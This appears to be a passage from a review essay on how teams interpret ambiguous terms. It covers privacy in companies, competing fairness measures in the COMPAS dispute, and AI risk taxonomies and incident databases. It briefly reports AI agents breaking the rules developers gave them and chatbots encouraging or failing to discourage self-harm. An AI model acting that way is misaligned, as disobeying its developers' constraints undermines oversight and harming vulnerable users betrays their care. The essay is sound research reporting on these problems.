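It is less certain that their own executives meant something else by "privacy" and failed to notice the difference, because neither study reports asking engineers and privacy officers what the other group meant by the word.

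### Room for judgement

Bamberger and Mulligan concluded that some ambiguity in American law had contributed to the officers' ambitions, because it let them use their own judgement and ask their companies for more than the law required. In 1994 the management scholar H. Jeff Smith had blamed the law's ambiguity when he found that few of the seven American companies he studied paid any attention to privacy, and he recommended stronger, European-style regulation. American law had moved no closer to Europe's when Bamberger and Mulligan began their interviews, yet companies now had privacy officers, regular audits and a professional community.

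Outside pressure also helped the officers. The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, a phrase broad enough to still apply as consumers' expectations change. Some officers had their jobs because of an FTC case against their employer. State laws had begun to require companies to disclose data breaches, and journalists and campaigners were paying attention. Bamberger and Mulligan feared that reforms centred on more consent forms would displace the broader aim of protecting people's expectations.

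Waldman thinks the same ambiguity does harm lower down the company. An engineer with a deadline cannot easily build "trust" into a product, so they substitute one of two simpler ideas, notice or encryption. Both accounts could be right, because a vague duty means different things to people with different amounts of power. A privacy officer who has the board's attention can use the vague duty to demand a better product, while an engineer is more likely to reduce it to a task that fits the schedule. Eisenberg similarly observed that strategic ambiguity favours people who already have standing.

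Ambiguity also helps less when companies think punishment is unlikely. A former general counsel told Waldman that "the fairly low risk of an enforcement action" was a reason not to press engineers to change a design.

The meaning of privacy is still unsettled. *FTC Consumer Protection Chief* (AdExchanger, 2025) reports that Chris Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in September 2025 that whether data is private depends on the context and on each person's preferences. This describes the case of the woman reading about eating disorders very well, but an engineer would need help to build a product from it.

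### Privacy engineers as translators

Some companies now employ people to provide that help. Samarin, Rao Narla and colleagues, in *Defining Privacy Engineering as a Profession* (2025), interviewed 27 people in the United States who said they worked in privacy engineering. The interviewees turn laws and policies into technical requirements, review designs and explain systems to lawyers. One described working with product teams to identify risks and then checking that the teams had dealt with them.

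This is a clear improvement on a late review that checks only whether a product can be hacked. For the running app, a privacy engineer could ask which articles the advertising system uses and propose excluding those about health. The engineering team could act on that request in a way it could not act on an instruction to be trustworthy.

However, most participants said that their own job as translators had not been strictly defined. Some wrote code, while others mainly gave advice. Several said that colleagues confused them with more familiar specialists such as security engineers, even though part of their job is to clear up the long-standing confusion between privacy and security.

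Their influence also depended on their department. Those in legal departments could more easily invoke the law but struggled to get technical changes made, while those in engineering could more easily influence the design but found it harder to win the lawyers' approval.

Translation did little to resolve conflicts of interest. One participant described the pull between collecting more data and protecting it as "almost like a political struggle". Another thought companies took security more seriously because a security chief could go to prison. Managers mostly judged privacy engineers informally, and sometimes by the absence of incidents, which is hard to attribute to anyone's work. If a privacy engineer persuaded the running app's team to stop using health articles, the most visible result might be a fall in advertising revenue.

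Yao and colleagues interviewed 12 interface designers in several countries, who faced similar conflicts. Most defined privacy first as protecting data from misuse, much as the engineers had, but many also talked about users' trust and a moral duty to users. One had wanted to do more than the law required, a goal the privacy officers had also described. The designer had formed this view partly by working closely with other professions, having carried out privacy impact assessments with a business analyst and a legal team a few years before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect.

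Closer contact did not always lead to agreement. A designer at an online retailer described a dispute over the banner asking visitors to accept tracking cookies. The dispute reached management, who told the team to do only the minimum. Everyone involved seems to have understood what the banner was for. Other designers said that free products needed advertising revenue, that clients or managers made the final decision, and that they had no control over what developers did with data behind the screen. In Carlile's terms, they had moved past differences in meaning to conflicts of interest.

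The two studies suggest that specialists and closer collaboration narrow the gap in understanding for the teams they reach. The studies cannot show by how much, because neither followed a company over time or interviewed the other colleagues involved in the translation. Both also relied on people with a strong interest in privacy. Yao and colleagues deliberately recruited designers who already cared about it, and half of Samarin and colleagues' participants worked for organisations with at least 100,000 employees, which can afford specialists.

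Companies are still changing who does this work. Spencer Stuart's *The Chief Privacy Officer's New Priorities* (2025), a paper from an executive search firm, describes privacy teams that are adding engineers and other non-lawyers. It also describes companies dividing the work between a legal group and an operational one, which could separate the two sides again. Dinstein and Brown, in *Is the privacy pro role dead?*, mention moves by some leading technology companies to eliminate the chief privacy officer. If the running app's company did that, it might have nobody left whose job was to ask whether customers would feel betrayed.

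## "Fairness" in AI product teams

Both sides in the best-known dispute about fairness in AI had exact definitions of it, unlike most of the people who disagreed about privacy. The dispute was about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answered a questionnaire, and software turned their answers into a score from 1 to 10. The county used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

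In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Its reporters had taken people scored in 2013 and 2014 and checked whether police arrested them again within two years. They treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
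|---|---|---|
| Higher score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica compared false positive rates, meaning the share of people with no new arrest who had received a higher score. The rate was 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS and is now called equivant, compared the score's precision (also called its positive predictive value), meaning the share of people with higher scores who had a new arrest. This was 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. A higher score therefore meant roughly the same likelihood of a new arrest for both groups, and Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejected the finding of racial bias.

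The two measures suit different people. A judge wants to know how likely a defendant with a given score is to reoffend, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the risk of getting a high score anyway. ProPublica quoted Northpointe as saying the error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that the score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

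The measures are also easy to confuse. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica gave the right counts but wrote that COMPAS had misclassified 45% of "black, higher risk defendants". The 45% is the share of black defendants with no new arrest who had received higher scores. Among defendants with higher scores, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so the error rate ProPublica described was actually higher for white defendants.

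Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found a processing error that had raised the two-year reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affected precision but barely changed the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why the score could not satisfy both sides

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' demands conflict mathematically. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of a group who reoffend. Let PPV be the score's precision and TPR its detection rate, the share of reoffenders whom it flags. Then:

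false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

The formula follows from counting people. Multiplying the number of people who reoffend by the share of them the score flags gives the number of correct flags. Precision then determines the number of wrong flags. Dividing that number by the number of people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a score has a precision of 0.7 and a detection rate of 0.7 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of the first group reoffend and only a fifth of the second do.

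| | 50% base rate | 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 140 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 60 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

People in the first group who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the second, although the score is equally precise and catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups. Equal precision and equal false positive rates cannot both hold here unless the score catches a different share of reoffenders in each group. A designer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 7.5% and keep precision at 0.7 only by letting the score catch 17.5% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 70% in the second group.

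*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out that the conflict disappears if the groups have the same base rate or the score produces no false positives. Neither was true in Broward County, where the base rates in ProPublica's data were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova found that the gap in error rates was also large when only scores above 7 counted as high risk, the cutoff some critics thought ProPublica should have used.

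Mathematics alone cannot determine which measure to give up. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) suggests that the impossibility results mainly reveal conflicts between flawed criteria, which would make them less of an obstacle to fair systems than they seem. Either argument could end the conflict by removing one of the demands, but people would have to accept a view about what courts owe defendants. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes that definitions of fairness can be morally as well as mathematically incompatible.

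By the time Northpointe and ProPublica had answered each other, each knew what the other meant by a fair score, so their disagreement was in the open but unresolved.

### Model outputs and harms to users

Product teams seldom have a journalist to point out that colleagues are using two definitions of fairness. In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied 23 practitioners, including data scientists, engineers, product managers and designers, who had worked on fairness with colleagues in other jobs. The researchers interviewed 17 of them, from 12 organisations, and held five workshops that mixed people from different companies and professions.

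Technical staff tended to judge fairness by a model's outputs, while designers and product managers thought about the harms that users would notice. A software engineer said that technical colleagues gave little thought to how their models would interact with real customers. The user-facing staff understood customers' concerns better but often could not turn them into a test of the model.

An invented example shows how both groups could be right. A team builds a model that recommends job applicants for interview. A thousand men and a thousand women apply, and 300 in each group are suitable. The model recommends 200 men, of whom 140 are suitable, and 100 women, of whom 70 are suitable. The data scientist reports that the model is fair, since 70% of the recommended applicants in each group are suitable. The designer has talked to rejected applicants and thinks it is unfair, since the model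 passed over 230 of the 300 suitable women but only 160 of the 300 suitable men. The base rates are equal, so the arithmetic behind the COMPAS dispute does not make this gap unavoidable. If the two colleagues only say "fair", they may not discover that they have measured different things.

One designer told Deng and colleagues that conversations about fairness "stayed at a superficial level and went nowhere" when team members had not connected their understanding of the word with what it meant to their product's users. This sounds like hidden disagreement, although some of the designer's colleagues may have had no definite view.

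An expert at one workshop had realised that some coworkers didn't know about representational harms, which come from how a system portrays people, for example by stereotyping them. A team could equalise every error rate in its model across groups without noticing such harms.

### Joint sessions, glossaries and annotated guidelines

Deng and colleagues' participants had tried several fixes. A product manager turned some regular progress meetings into "co-evaluation meetings", where technical and user-facing staff assessed fairness together. They reviewed how the model could fail, the effects of each failure, and the model's false positive and false negative rates for their product. At every step in building the model, the product team stated a fairness requirement and the engineers wrote a specific guideline for meeting it. In another session, a designer drew the connections between colleagues'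 different evaluations as they talked. The designer said the group began to collaborate once they understood each other's goals, and "started to use similar terminologies".

Like Omega's risk workshops, these meetings made people discuss specifics. Teams can discuss fairness in general without considering who each type of error harms, but they have to consider it when they look at both error rates for a particular product.

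A data scientist at a company with healthcare services worked with user researchers to write a glossary that explained statistical terms through situations that could occur in the company's services. The terms included "demographic parity", which requires a system to give a favourable result to the same share of each group, and "equalised odds", which requires equal error rates across groups. Writing a glossary together gives colleagues a reason to compare meanings. For the recruitment model, an entry on equal precision could warn that this measure doesn't show how many suitable women the model has missed.

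Company guidelines also had to be adapted to specific products. The product manager who ran the joint meetings added examples and questions to an employer's general fairness guidelines, asking what each line meant for a product that detects sentiment in text. A designer made a similar guide that listed a system's users and the other people it might affect. Two data scientists from other companies said at a workshop that such material would be very useful.

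The evidence that these repairs helped comes from the participants themselves. The designer who said that colleagues started to understand each other had organised the session, and Deng et al. did not interview those colleagues separately to check. All the participants had chosen to work on fairness, so they had more reason than most to notice progress. They may well be right, since people who run meetings can often tell when a conversation improves. But better conversation is a weaker outcome than a better product, and Deng et al. report no product that a team changed or delayed as a result.

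The same product manager also scored product features from 1 to 10 and gave low scores to teams that had done no fairness analysis, because "Engineers, they just don't like low scores". This probably encouraged engineers to do an analysis, but a team could raise its score without making its product fairer. Another product manager called showing numbers to engineers a "trick to communicate" and doubted that numbers were the best way to represent fairness.

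After their company repeatedly rejected a fairness checklist, a data scientist added the checklist's questions to the privacy impact assessment, which every team had to complete before a launch. This spread the questions across the company, and people from other teams offered to help. The data scientist still doubted that the arrangement would last without more support from senior managers. The method also depends on having a privacy process that people take seriously, and everyone who described using the method worked for a company with at least 25,000 employees.

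Maintaining a shared meaning of fairness took work that managers often overlooked. An engineer wrote introductory material on fairness in their spare time, and it became part of the company's training for new staff. When a designer scheduled another fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether they had already found the answer at the last one. That question is reasonable if someone thinks of fairness as a property to measure once, but a new product or group of users might change the answer.

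### Taking the word apart

*This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) proposes replacing arguments over the word "fairness" with a list of narrower questions, to bring disagreements about its meaning into the open more systematically. The paper groups the questions under six headings: theory, relationship to society, unfairness, protection, provision and context. They include what fairness is for, from whose point of view something is fair, what fairness should provide, who has to provide it, and where the system under discussion begins and ends.

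Applied to COMPAS, the questions show fairly precisely where the parties disagreed. Mulligan and colleagues think the parties could probably agree that the purpose of fairness was to treat each defendant with dignity and as an individual. They differed over what fairness should provide. Northpointe and the courts wanted the same procedure for everyone and a score with a consistent meaning. ProPublica also wanted similar error rates across racial groups, partly because past policing had affected those groups differently.

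The last question is about the limits of the system, which Northpointe and ProPublica both neglected. They argued only about the score, but a judge decides whether a defendant goes home. Mulligan and colleagues cite interviews by the sociologist Angèle Christin, in which a senior judge said of such tools, "I don't look at the numbers." Some probation officers adjusted the information they entered until they got the score they thought a defendant deserved. When people ignore or manipulate scores, equal error rates in the software don't guarantee equal treatment in court.

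Mulligan and colleagues aimed for "meaningful contestation" and do not claim that their list settles disagreements. They call their tools "necessary, but insufficient" for work across disciplines. They tried the questions on COMPAS three years after the dispute began, when its main arguments were already public. One author hoped to use the list in planned trials of risk scores in California, but the paper contains no evidence from a team that used it while designing a product.

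The list could not have settled the central question about COMPAS, because Chouldechova's formula rules out giving both sides what they wanted, so somebody has to choose. Asking the list's questions may still reveal a decision that people can accept for different reasons. For example, Mulligan and colleagues distinguish between using low scores to release people automatically, with a full hearing for everyone else, and using high scores to detain people automatically. A judge who wants a less crowded jail and a campaigner who worries about false positives might both accept the first arrangement. A defendant wrongly given a high score would still spend time in jail before a hearing, but the score would not decide the case. The judge and the campaigner would be agreeing on a practice without sharing a theory behind it, which is the kind of agreement Sunstein described.

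Exposing a disagreement can also make a team's work harder. Once the data scientist and the designer of the recruitment model know that they want different things, one of them may have to give way, perhaps to whoever controls the launch date. But the person who decides will at least know that there was a choice.

### When "assumption" is ambiguous too

Teams often try to make their choices explicit by writing down their assumptions, which many documentation forms for AI models call for. Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 machine-learning practitioners for *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* and found that they disagreed on what an assumption was. Some saw assumptions as starting points outside the technical work. For one developer, the most basic was that "human behavior can be modeled with numbers". Others meant choices within the work, such as trusting a data source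 or accepting a business goal.

The interviews were about assumptions in general, but what people count as an assumption matters for fairness. COMPAS was supposed to predict reoffending, but the data recorded arrests. One engineer might list "a new arrest means a new crime" as an assumption to check, while another might consider it part of the task and leave the form blank. If police are more likely to arrest black people for the same conduct, this assumption affects both precision and the false positive rate, and the blank form doesn't record the problem.

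What people wrote and read also depended on their jobs. Safety and legal teams usually wrote the compliance reports, while developers thought in terms of inputs and outputs. A data scientist who used large language models went straight to the technical documents and treated the accompanying safety reports as "terms and conditions". A company's careful definition of "fair" would not help that data scientist if it appeared only in a safety report.

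Numbers did not remove the ambiguity. One scientist stopped showing a model's exact confidence scores because users might think the difference between 0.95 and 0.97 was meaningful when it was not. The scientist used "high", "medium" and "low" instead, but people could then disagree about what those words meant.

Mothilal and colleagues suggest recording each assumption together with the conclusion it supports. In their example, from Google's report on its PaLM 2 language model, Google answered only "No" when a form asked whether it had prioritised any groups in choosing annotators, the people who label data. Under their proposal, Google would also have to explain why it thought a group of annotators chosen this way was inclusive enough, and a colleague could then challenge the reasoning. Mothilal and colleagues have not tested whether teams would fill in the longer form more thoughtfully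 than the short one.

### Fairness hazards in recruitment

*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) tests shared judgement more directly. It adapts a method that safety engineers use to find dangerous conditions early. Analysts draw a diagram of a process, mark where unfair treatment might arise, rate its impact and likelihood, and propose changes. The researchers applied the method to recruitment at a European machinery manufacturer with about 2,000 employees and at a university school with about 150. They examined human decisions and the use of AI to write job adverts and interview questions.

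Two researchers worked separately on copies of the same diagrams. At the manufacturer, they found 15 hazards between them, but only seven appeared on both lists. At the school, they both found six of 14. Both knew the method, and one had led its development, so the lists of a product manager and a lawyer using it for the first time might well overlap less.

The low overlap seems to come mostly from oversights rather than different ideas of fairness, because the two researchers discussed each of the 16 hazards that only one of them had found and kept them all. They may also have been reluctant to reject each other's entries because they needed a joint list. Either way, a single analyst would have missed several hazards that the pair considered real, which is a good practical argument for joint evaluation.

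Human resources staff then reviewed the results and disputed some of them. The researchers had warned that subjective requirements in job descriptions could put off qualified people. The manufacturer's director replied that if a job required an extrovert, an introvert was not qualified for it. At the school, the researchers had written that nobody was responsible for checking that recruitment followed the procedure. The manager in charge of appointing professors pointed out that this was her job, and that no appointment could go ahead without the necessary signatures.

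The director's objection touches on a weakness in the ratings. The method assigns no risk to a distinction that is intentional and justified, such as a genuine job requirement. Analysts therefore have to decide whether a preference for extroverts is justified before they can rate it, and people are most likely to disagree about this. A reader who sees only "None" in the risk column cannot tell whether the decision was obvious or followed a long argument. Broccia and colleagues ask analysts to document such cases, but they had no detailed guidance for making the ratings consistent and left that for later research. In an earlier focus group on the method, one academic said, "For me, the word 'fairness' itself is tricky."

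Staff at both organisations found the exercise useful. The director said it had raised topics she needed to think about, and the school's staff realised that some of their routine practices already protected applicants. They also liked the idea of asking appointment committee members to record their views before the discussion, so that quieter members would have a say. These reactions came from three people in human resources, soon after they saw the analysis. Broccia and colleagues did not follow up to see what the organisations changed.

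Even full agreement about a hazard did not always lead to action. The researchers warned the manufacturer that a CV's layout could influence reviewers, and suggested that all applicants use a standard form. The director called the hazard "super realistic" but rejected the form because she thought it would feel like "policing" people at their first contact with the company. No applicants took part in the review, so nobody asked them whether they would have preferred a standard form.

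## What happens when people classify with AI risk taxonomies

The fairness hazard analysis covered one recruitment process at a time. Most AI risk taxonomies are much broader, because they are designed for people in any organisation to sort any AI risk. Peter Slattery and colleagues first published one of the largest, the MIT AI Risk Repository, in 2024 to give researchers, companies and governments a common frame of reference in place of many partial lists.

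Slattery's team collected its risks from those earlier lists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this collection with 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, arranged in seven domains and 24 sub-domains.

| Domain | Sub-domains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unfair treatment of a group, toxic content |
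| Privacy and security | 2 | Loss of privacy, weaknesses that attackers can exploit |
| Misinformation | 2 | False information, loss of a shared view of reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Fraud, weapons and cyberattacks |
| Human–computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance on AI |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6 | Unemployment, concentration of power |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Dangerous capabilities, systems whose goals conflict with people's |

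Slattery's team put each risk in the single most relevant sub-domain, although the sub-domains overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities, such as designing weapons, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or a system's own goals. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, an AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Two people could therefore classify it differently without either misreading the definitions.

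### Half the risks in one domain

In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) tested the MIT taxonomy on people who might have to use it. They recruited 26 workers who used AI every day in software engineering, data science, design, healthcare and finance. Each worker read five descriptions of how an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with some independence, could go wrong in a particular job. They then sorted all five with each of three taxonomies, giving 130 classifications per taxonomy. The taxonomies came in random order under neutral names, and workers could answer "no good fit".

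With the MIT taxonomy, workers put 52% of their classifications in one domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations". La Malfa and colleagues called this domain a catch-all and thought it made the taxonomy look easier to use than it was. Workers found a category for 96.2% to 97.7% of the risks, depending on the taxonomy, a difference of two classifications out of 130.

A family doctor classifying a case in which an AI agent prescribed the wrong medication wrote that the MIT taxonomy "emphasized the technical AI failure rather than the medical risk to patients". None of its seven domains is specifically about physical injury. The case could go under system failures because the agent was wrong, under misinformation because it gave false advice, or under overreliance if a clinician accepted the advice without checking. An engineer looking for something to repair might be satisfied with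 system failures, but the doctor wanted a category for what could happen to the patient.

The test favoured a different taxonomy, which La Malfa and colleagues had written themselves. They had used a language model to generate 8,356 descriptions of workplace risks and built 15 categories largely from them. The workers then sorted new descriptions, some of them generated by the same process. Workers rated this taxonomy's ease of use at 5.75 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.46 for an earlier taxonomy for generative AI. La Malfa and colleagues left the MIT taxonomy out of their head-to-head comparison because of the catch-all.

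The choice of risks probably also helps explain why so many descriptions fall in one MIT domain. Even in La Malfa and colleagues' own taxonomy, two of the 15 categories, "erroneous actions" by agents and "capability erosion" (workers' loss of skills and oversight), hold 52% of the generated descriptions. The MIT domain's six sub-domains could separate some of the cases, but this would help an engineer who reads the detailed entries more than an executive who sees only the seven headings.

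Ease-of-use ratings do not measure whether people agree. Each worker rated how easy it was to sort five randomly drawn descriptions, but two workers could both find the task easy and still sort the same case differently. A catch-all category also increases agreement by chance, which Cohen's kappa would correct for but an ease-of-use rating cannot.

La Malfa and colleagues also compared the wording of their category definitions and found very little overlap. This comparison is a useful check on the drafting, but people can still confuse two categories whose definitions share no words, as the doctor's case shows.

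### "Risk management" in 13 documents

Organisations also need common names for mitigations, the actions that make a risk less likely or less harmful. For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. The documents included the vetoed Californian bill SB 1047 and guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The team sorted the mitigations into four categories and 23 sub-categories.

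All 13 documents mention risk management, and 125 of the mitigations belong under that heading. But some documents don't define the term, and the others define it in different ways. Most definitions include finding, evaluating and reducing risks. Some add the rules and culture that support this work, and others emphasise monitoring a system after release. Two companies could therefore truthfully tell a regulator that they practise risk management, even if only one of them keeps monitoring its product after launch.

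The review found similar variation in "red teaming", which broadly means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Documents differ on who should do it and what they should look for. A promise to red-team a model could mean an afternoon's work by its developers or several weeks' work by outside specialists.

People sometimes know that they don't understand a term. In a 2023 survey of AI experts by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, which the review cites, 26% answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, the approach that gave Alpha its 80 categories. That was the highest share for any practice in the survey. An expert who admits not knowing the term will probably ask what it means, but one with a different definition in mind may not.

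Saeri and colleagues admit that their taxonomy does not settle what risk management means. Several of its other sub-categories, such as risk disclosure and monitoring after deployment, cover activities that some documents include in risk management. The team also could not place 16 mitigations, including "safety culture" and "avoiding hype". They found safety culture hard to translate into a discrete action. A company that used the taxonomy as a checklist would have no entry for safety culture, although NASA's habit of flying with known faults was partly cultural.

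### One definition, many forecasts

People can disagree about how much a risk matters even when it is precisely defined. Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues, including Slattery, ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. It involved 272 AI experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. The experts read the Repository's definition of each of the 24 risks before rating it.

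For each risk they knew about, the experts estimated the harm it would cause over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations added no new AI safeguards.

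The experts' overall severity scores clustered around the middle level, "substantial", but their estimates of the probability of catastrophe varied widely. They disagreed more about risks with no track record, such as dangerous capabilities and AI systems with goals of their own, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime. Two experts who accept the same definition of dangerous capabilities can still recommend very different budgets for dealing with them if one thinks a catastrophe is ten times as likely as the other does.

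The Delphi method is meant to remove disagreements that come from misunderstood definitions, so much of the remaining disagreement was probably real. Some of it may still have come from the severity scale, which covered ten kinds of harm, so one expert may have been thinking of deaths and another of financial losses. Saeri and colleagues also suspect that different kinds of harm at the same level were not equally severe. The scale rated permanent authoritarian rule as severe as a million deaths, but they suggest it might be closer to 100 million.

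The experts did interpret one risk, "AI welfare", in different ways. When they rated who was responsible for addressing it, their comments showed that some took it to mean harm to AI systems and others harm to people, which the ratings alone would not have revealed. Saeri and colleagues left these ratings out of their charts and warned readers not to take the low scores to mean that the risk was unimportant.

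The experts also disagreed about who should act. They broadly agreed that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI bore the most responsibility, but were less sure about companies that supply computing power or data. Saeri and colleagues consider this mainly a disagreement about values, since it depends on how far along a supply chain people think blame should reach. Neither more evidence nor a better definition of the risk would settle it.

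The study is weaker evidence that experts share the Repository's vocabulary, because the organisers supplied the names and definitions and participants never had to assign a real event to one of the 24 risks. The participants may also have been more worried about AI than other experts, since some had volunteered and all rated only risks in their own fields.

### IBM's list and its developers' worries

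IBM's own taxonomy, the AI Risk Atlas, combines risks from several frameworks and links them to possible safeguards. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who had built AI agents and tried to reduce the agents' risks. Before the interviews, the developers rated how relevant risks from the Atlas were to their products. They then talked about recent discussions in their teams, ranked five of the Atlas risks, and mapped the causes, consequences and safeguards for one risk they had tried to reduce.

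The researchers identified ten risks in the developers' accounts. The most common, which 19 developers raised, was that an agent would get things wrong. The Atlas did not fully cover three of the ten: agents breaking the rules developers gave them, errors that build up over many steps, and delays that build up in the same way. Eight developers mentioned rule-breaking, and one said that "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints". The ranking exercise could not show how important these three risks were to the developers, because it used only risks from the Atlas.

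The Atlas also lists effects on jobs, human dignity and the environment, but these wider effects seldom concerned the developers. They prioritised risks that could stop a product working, put off users or clients, or break the law. One developer postponed work on the risk that an agent would exploit users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now".

Developers who recognised the same risk could still understand it differently. The Atlas entry on accountability explains that it is hard to assign responsibility for an agent's actions. One developer saw the agent as a tool and thought that if it worked badly, "the office worker is to blame". Another said that if an agent made a mistake, "you don't want to fire an employee because of it". Both could mark accountability as relevant to their product, and a manager who saw only the two marks would think they agreed.

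Naming a risk also didn't settle who would deal with it. Fifteen developers said they had little control over risks in components that other teams had built, or considered some risks outside their job. One, who called himself "the tech guy", could make an agent's results as reproducible as possible but thought any remaining problem was the organisation's responsibility. Waldman heard similar views from engineers about privacy. Twenty-two developers also mentioned the engineering effort that safeguards require.

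The developers did act on many of the risks they recognised, mostly by limiting what their agents could do. Some required a user's approval before an agent deleted anything, while others gave agents fewer tools or replaced open-ended planning with a fixed sequence of steps. There is little sign that the Atlas prompted these decisions. Nine developers said they had little guidance on agents, and one reported "zero resources available". Lee and colleagues used the Atlas to run their interviews and did not test whether it had influenced the teams' work. They also chose people with experience of reducing risks, so other developers at IBM may have recognised fewer risks.

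### What counts as one incident

People who maintain incident databases classify past events, usually from news reports. Two of the best-known databases are the AI Incident Database, where human editors review submissions, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news articles. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the first database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards" in the second.

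The definitions explain a little of the gap. The AI Incident Database counts an alleged near miss as an incident, whereas the OECD would probably call it a hazard, meaning an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. More of the gap probably comes from how the OECD groups articles. Its software treats reports as one event only if they appear within about four days of each other, so a lawsuit over a death can enter the OECD's database as a new incident months later.

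Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm by an American user. The OECD's monitor produced eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database had two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six were about individual people, three were safety tests, and three described broader patterns, including a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. A simple count of "incidents" would have treated a death, a safety test and a company statistic as equivalent.

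Between January and April 2026, the researchers also consulted 42 AI risk and safety professionals, 31 by video and 11 in writing. The professionals worked in nine sectors, including banking, government, healthcare and universities. They had many standards and frameworks to choose from, but no common way to describe types of incident. Financial services organisations classified incidents so inconsistently that compliance teams relied on news links shared informally.

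Mengesha and colleagues proposed a template for questions rather than another list of categories. An analyst has to state who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which event to count and over what period. For the chatbots, the question was how many of the conversations in which American users sought support for self-harm over a year had encouraged it or failed to discourage it. Another analyst might prefer to count deaths, or only teenagers, but could see from the wording why the totals differed. Omega's requirement that managers name a cause and an effect worked in much the same way.

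### How often people agree

Three recent studies give figures for how well people agree when they label AI incidents or the responses to them, and each measured something different. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators labelled responses to incidents using 32 sub-categories. Mengesha and colleagues asked small groups of raters whether incidents matched a set question. Both studies also compared the people's answers with those of a language model, and both reported kappas:

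| Study | Task | Between people | Between the model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When AI Fails, What's Next?* | Label responses to incidents | 0.76 | 0.84 and 0.88 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Match incidents to a question about injuries from driverless cars | 0.56 on average | 0.69 on average |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Match incidents to a question about chatbots | 0.68 on average | 0.81 on average |

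In the third study, *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three of the researchers who had developed a taxonomy of AI security incidents used it to tag five cases. Their average score on an index of agreement was 0.71. They disagreed most about how to classify the harm, and two of the three knew much less about that subject than the third.

Most of these figures are higher than the ones for depression and anxiety in the DSM-5 trials, but the tasks were easier. People classifying an incident all read the same written account, whereas the psychiatrists each interviewed the patient separately. Agreement can also be much lower for one category than overall. The two annotators who reached 0.76 overall reached only 0.17 for "conflict of interest protections". In the mitigation review, only eight of the 831 mitigations belong to the sub-category of that name. If such protections are equally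 rare among responses to incidents, a few disagreements could have produced the low score.

According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), clearer definitions, examples and procedures reduced the differences between annotators but did not eliminate them, partly because the annotators had different cultural and personal experiences. An engineer, an executive and a compliance officer at the same company would also differ in professional experience, and none of these figures measures how well they would agree.

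### When a language model does the sorting

The two studies in the table suggest that a language model can agree with people more than people agree with each other. Agreement was lower in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, at about 0.55, but that study used a version of ChatGPT available in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues had only three or four raters per question and ran one model once, so they describe their comparison as a basic check.

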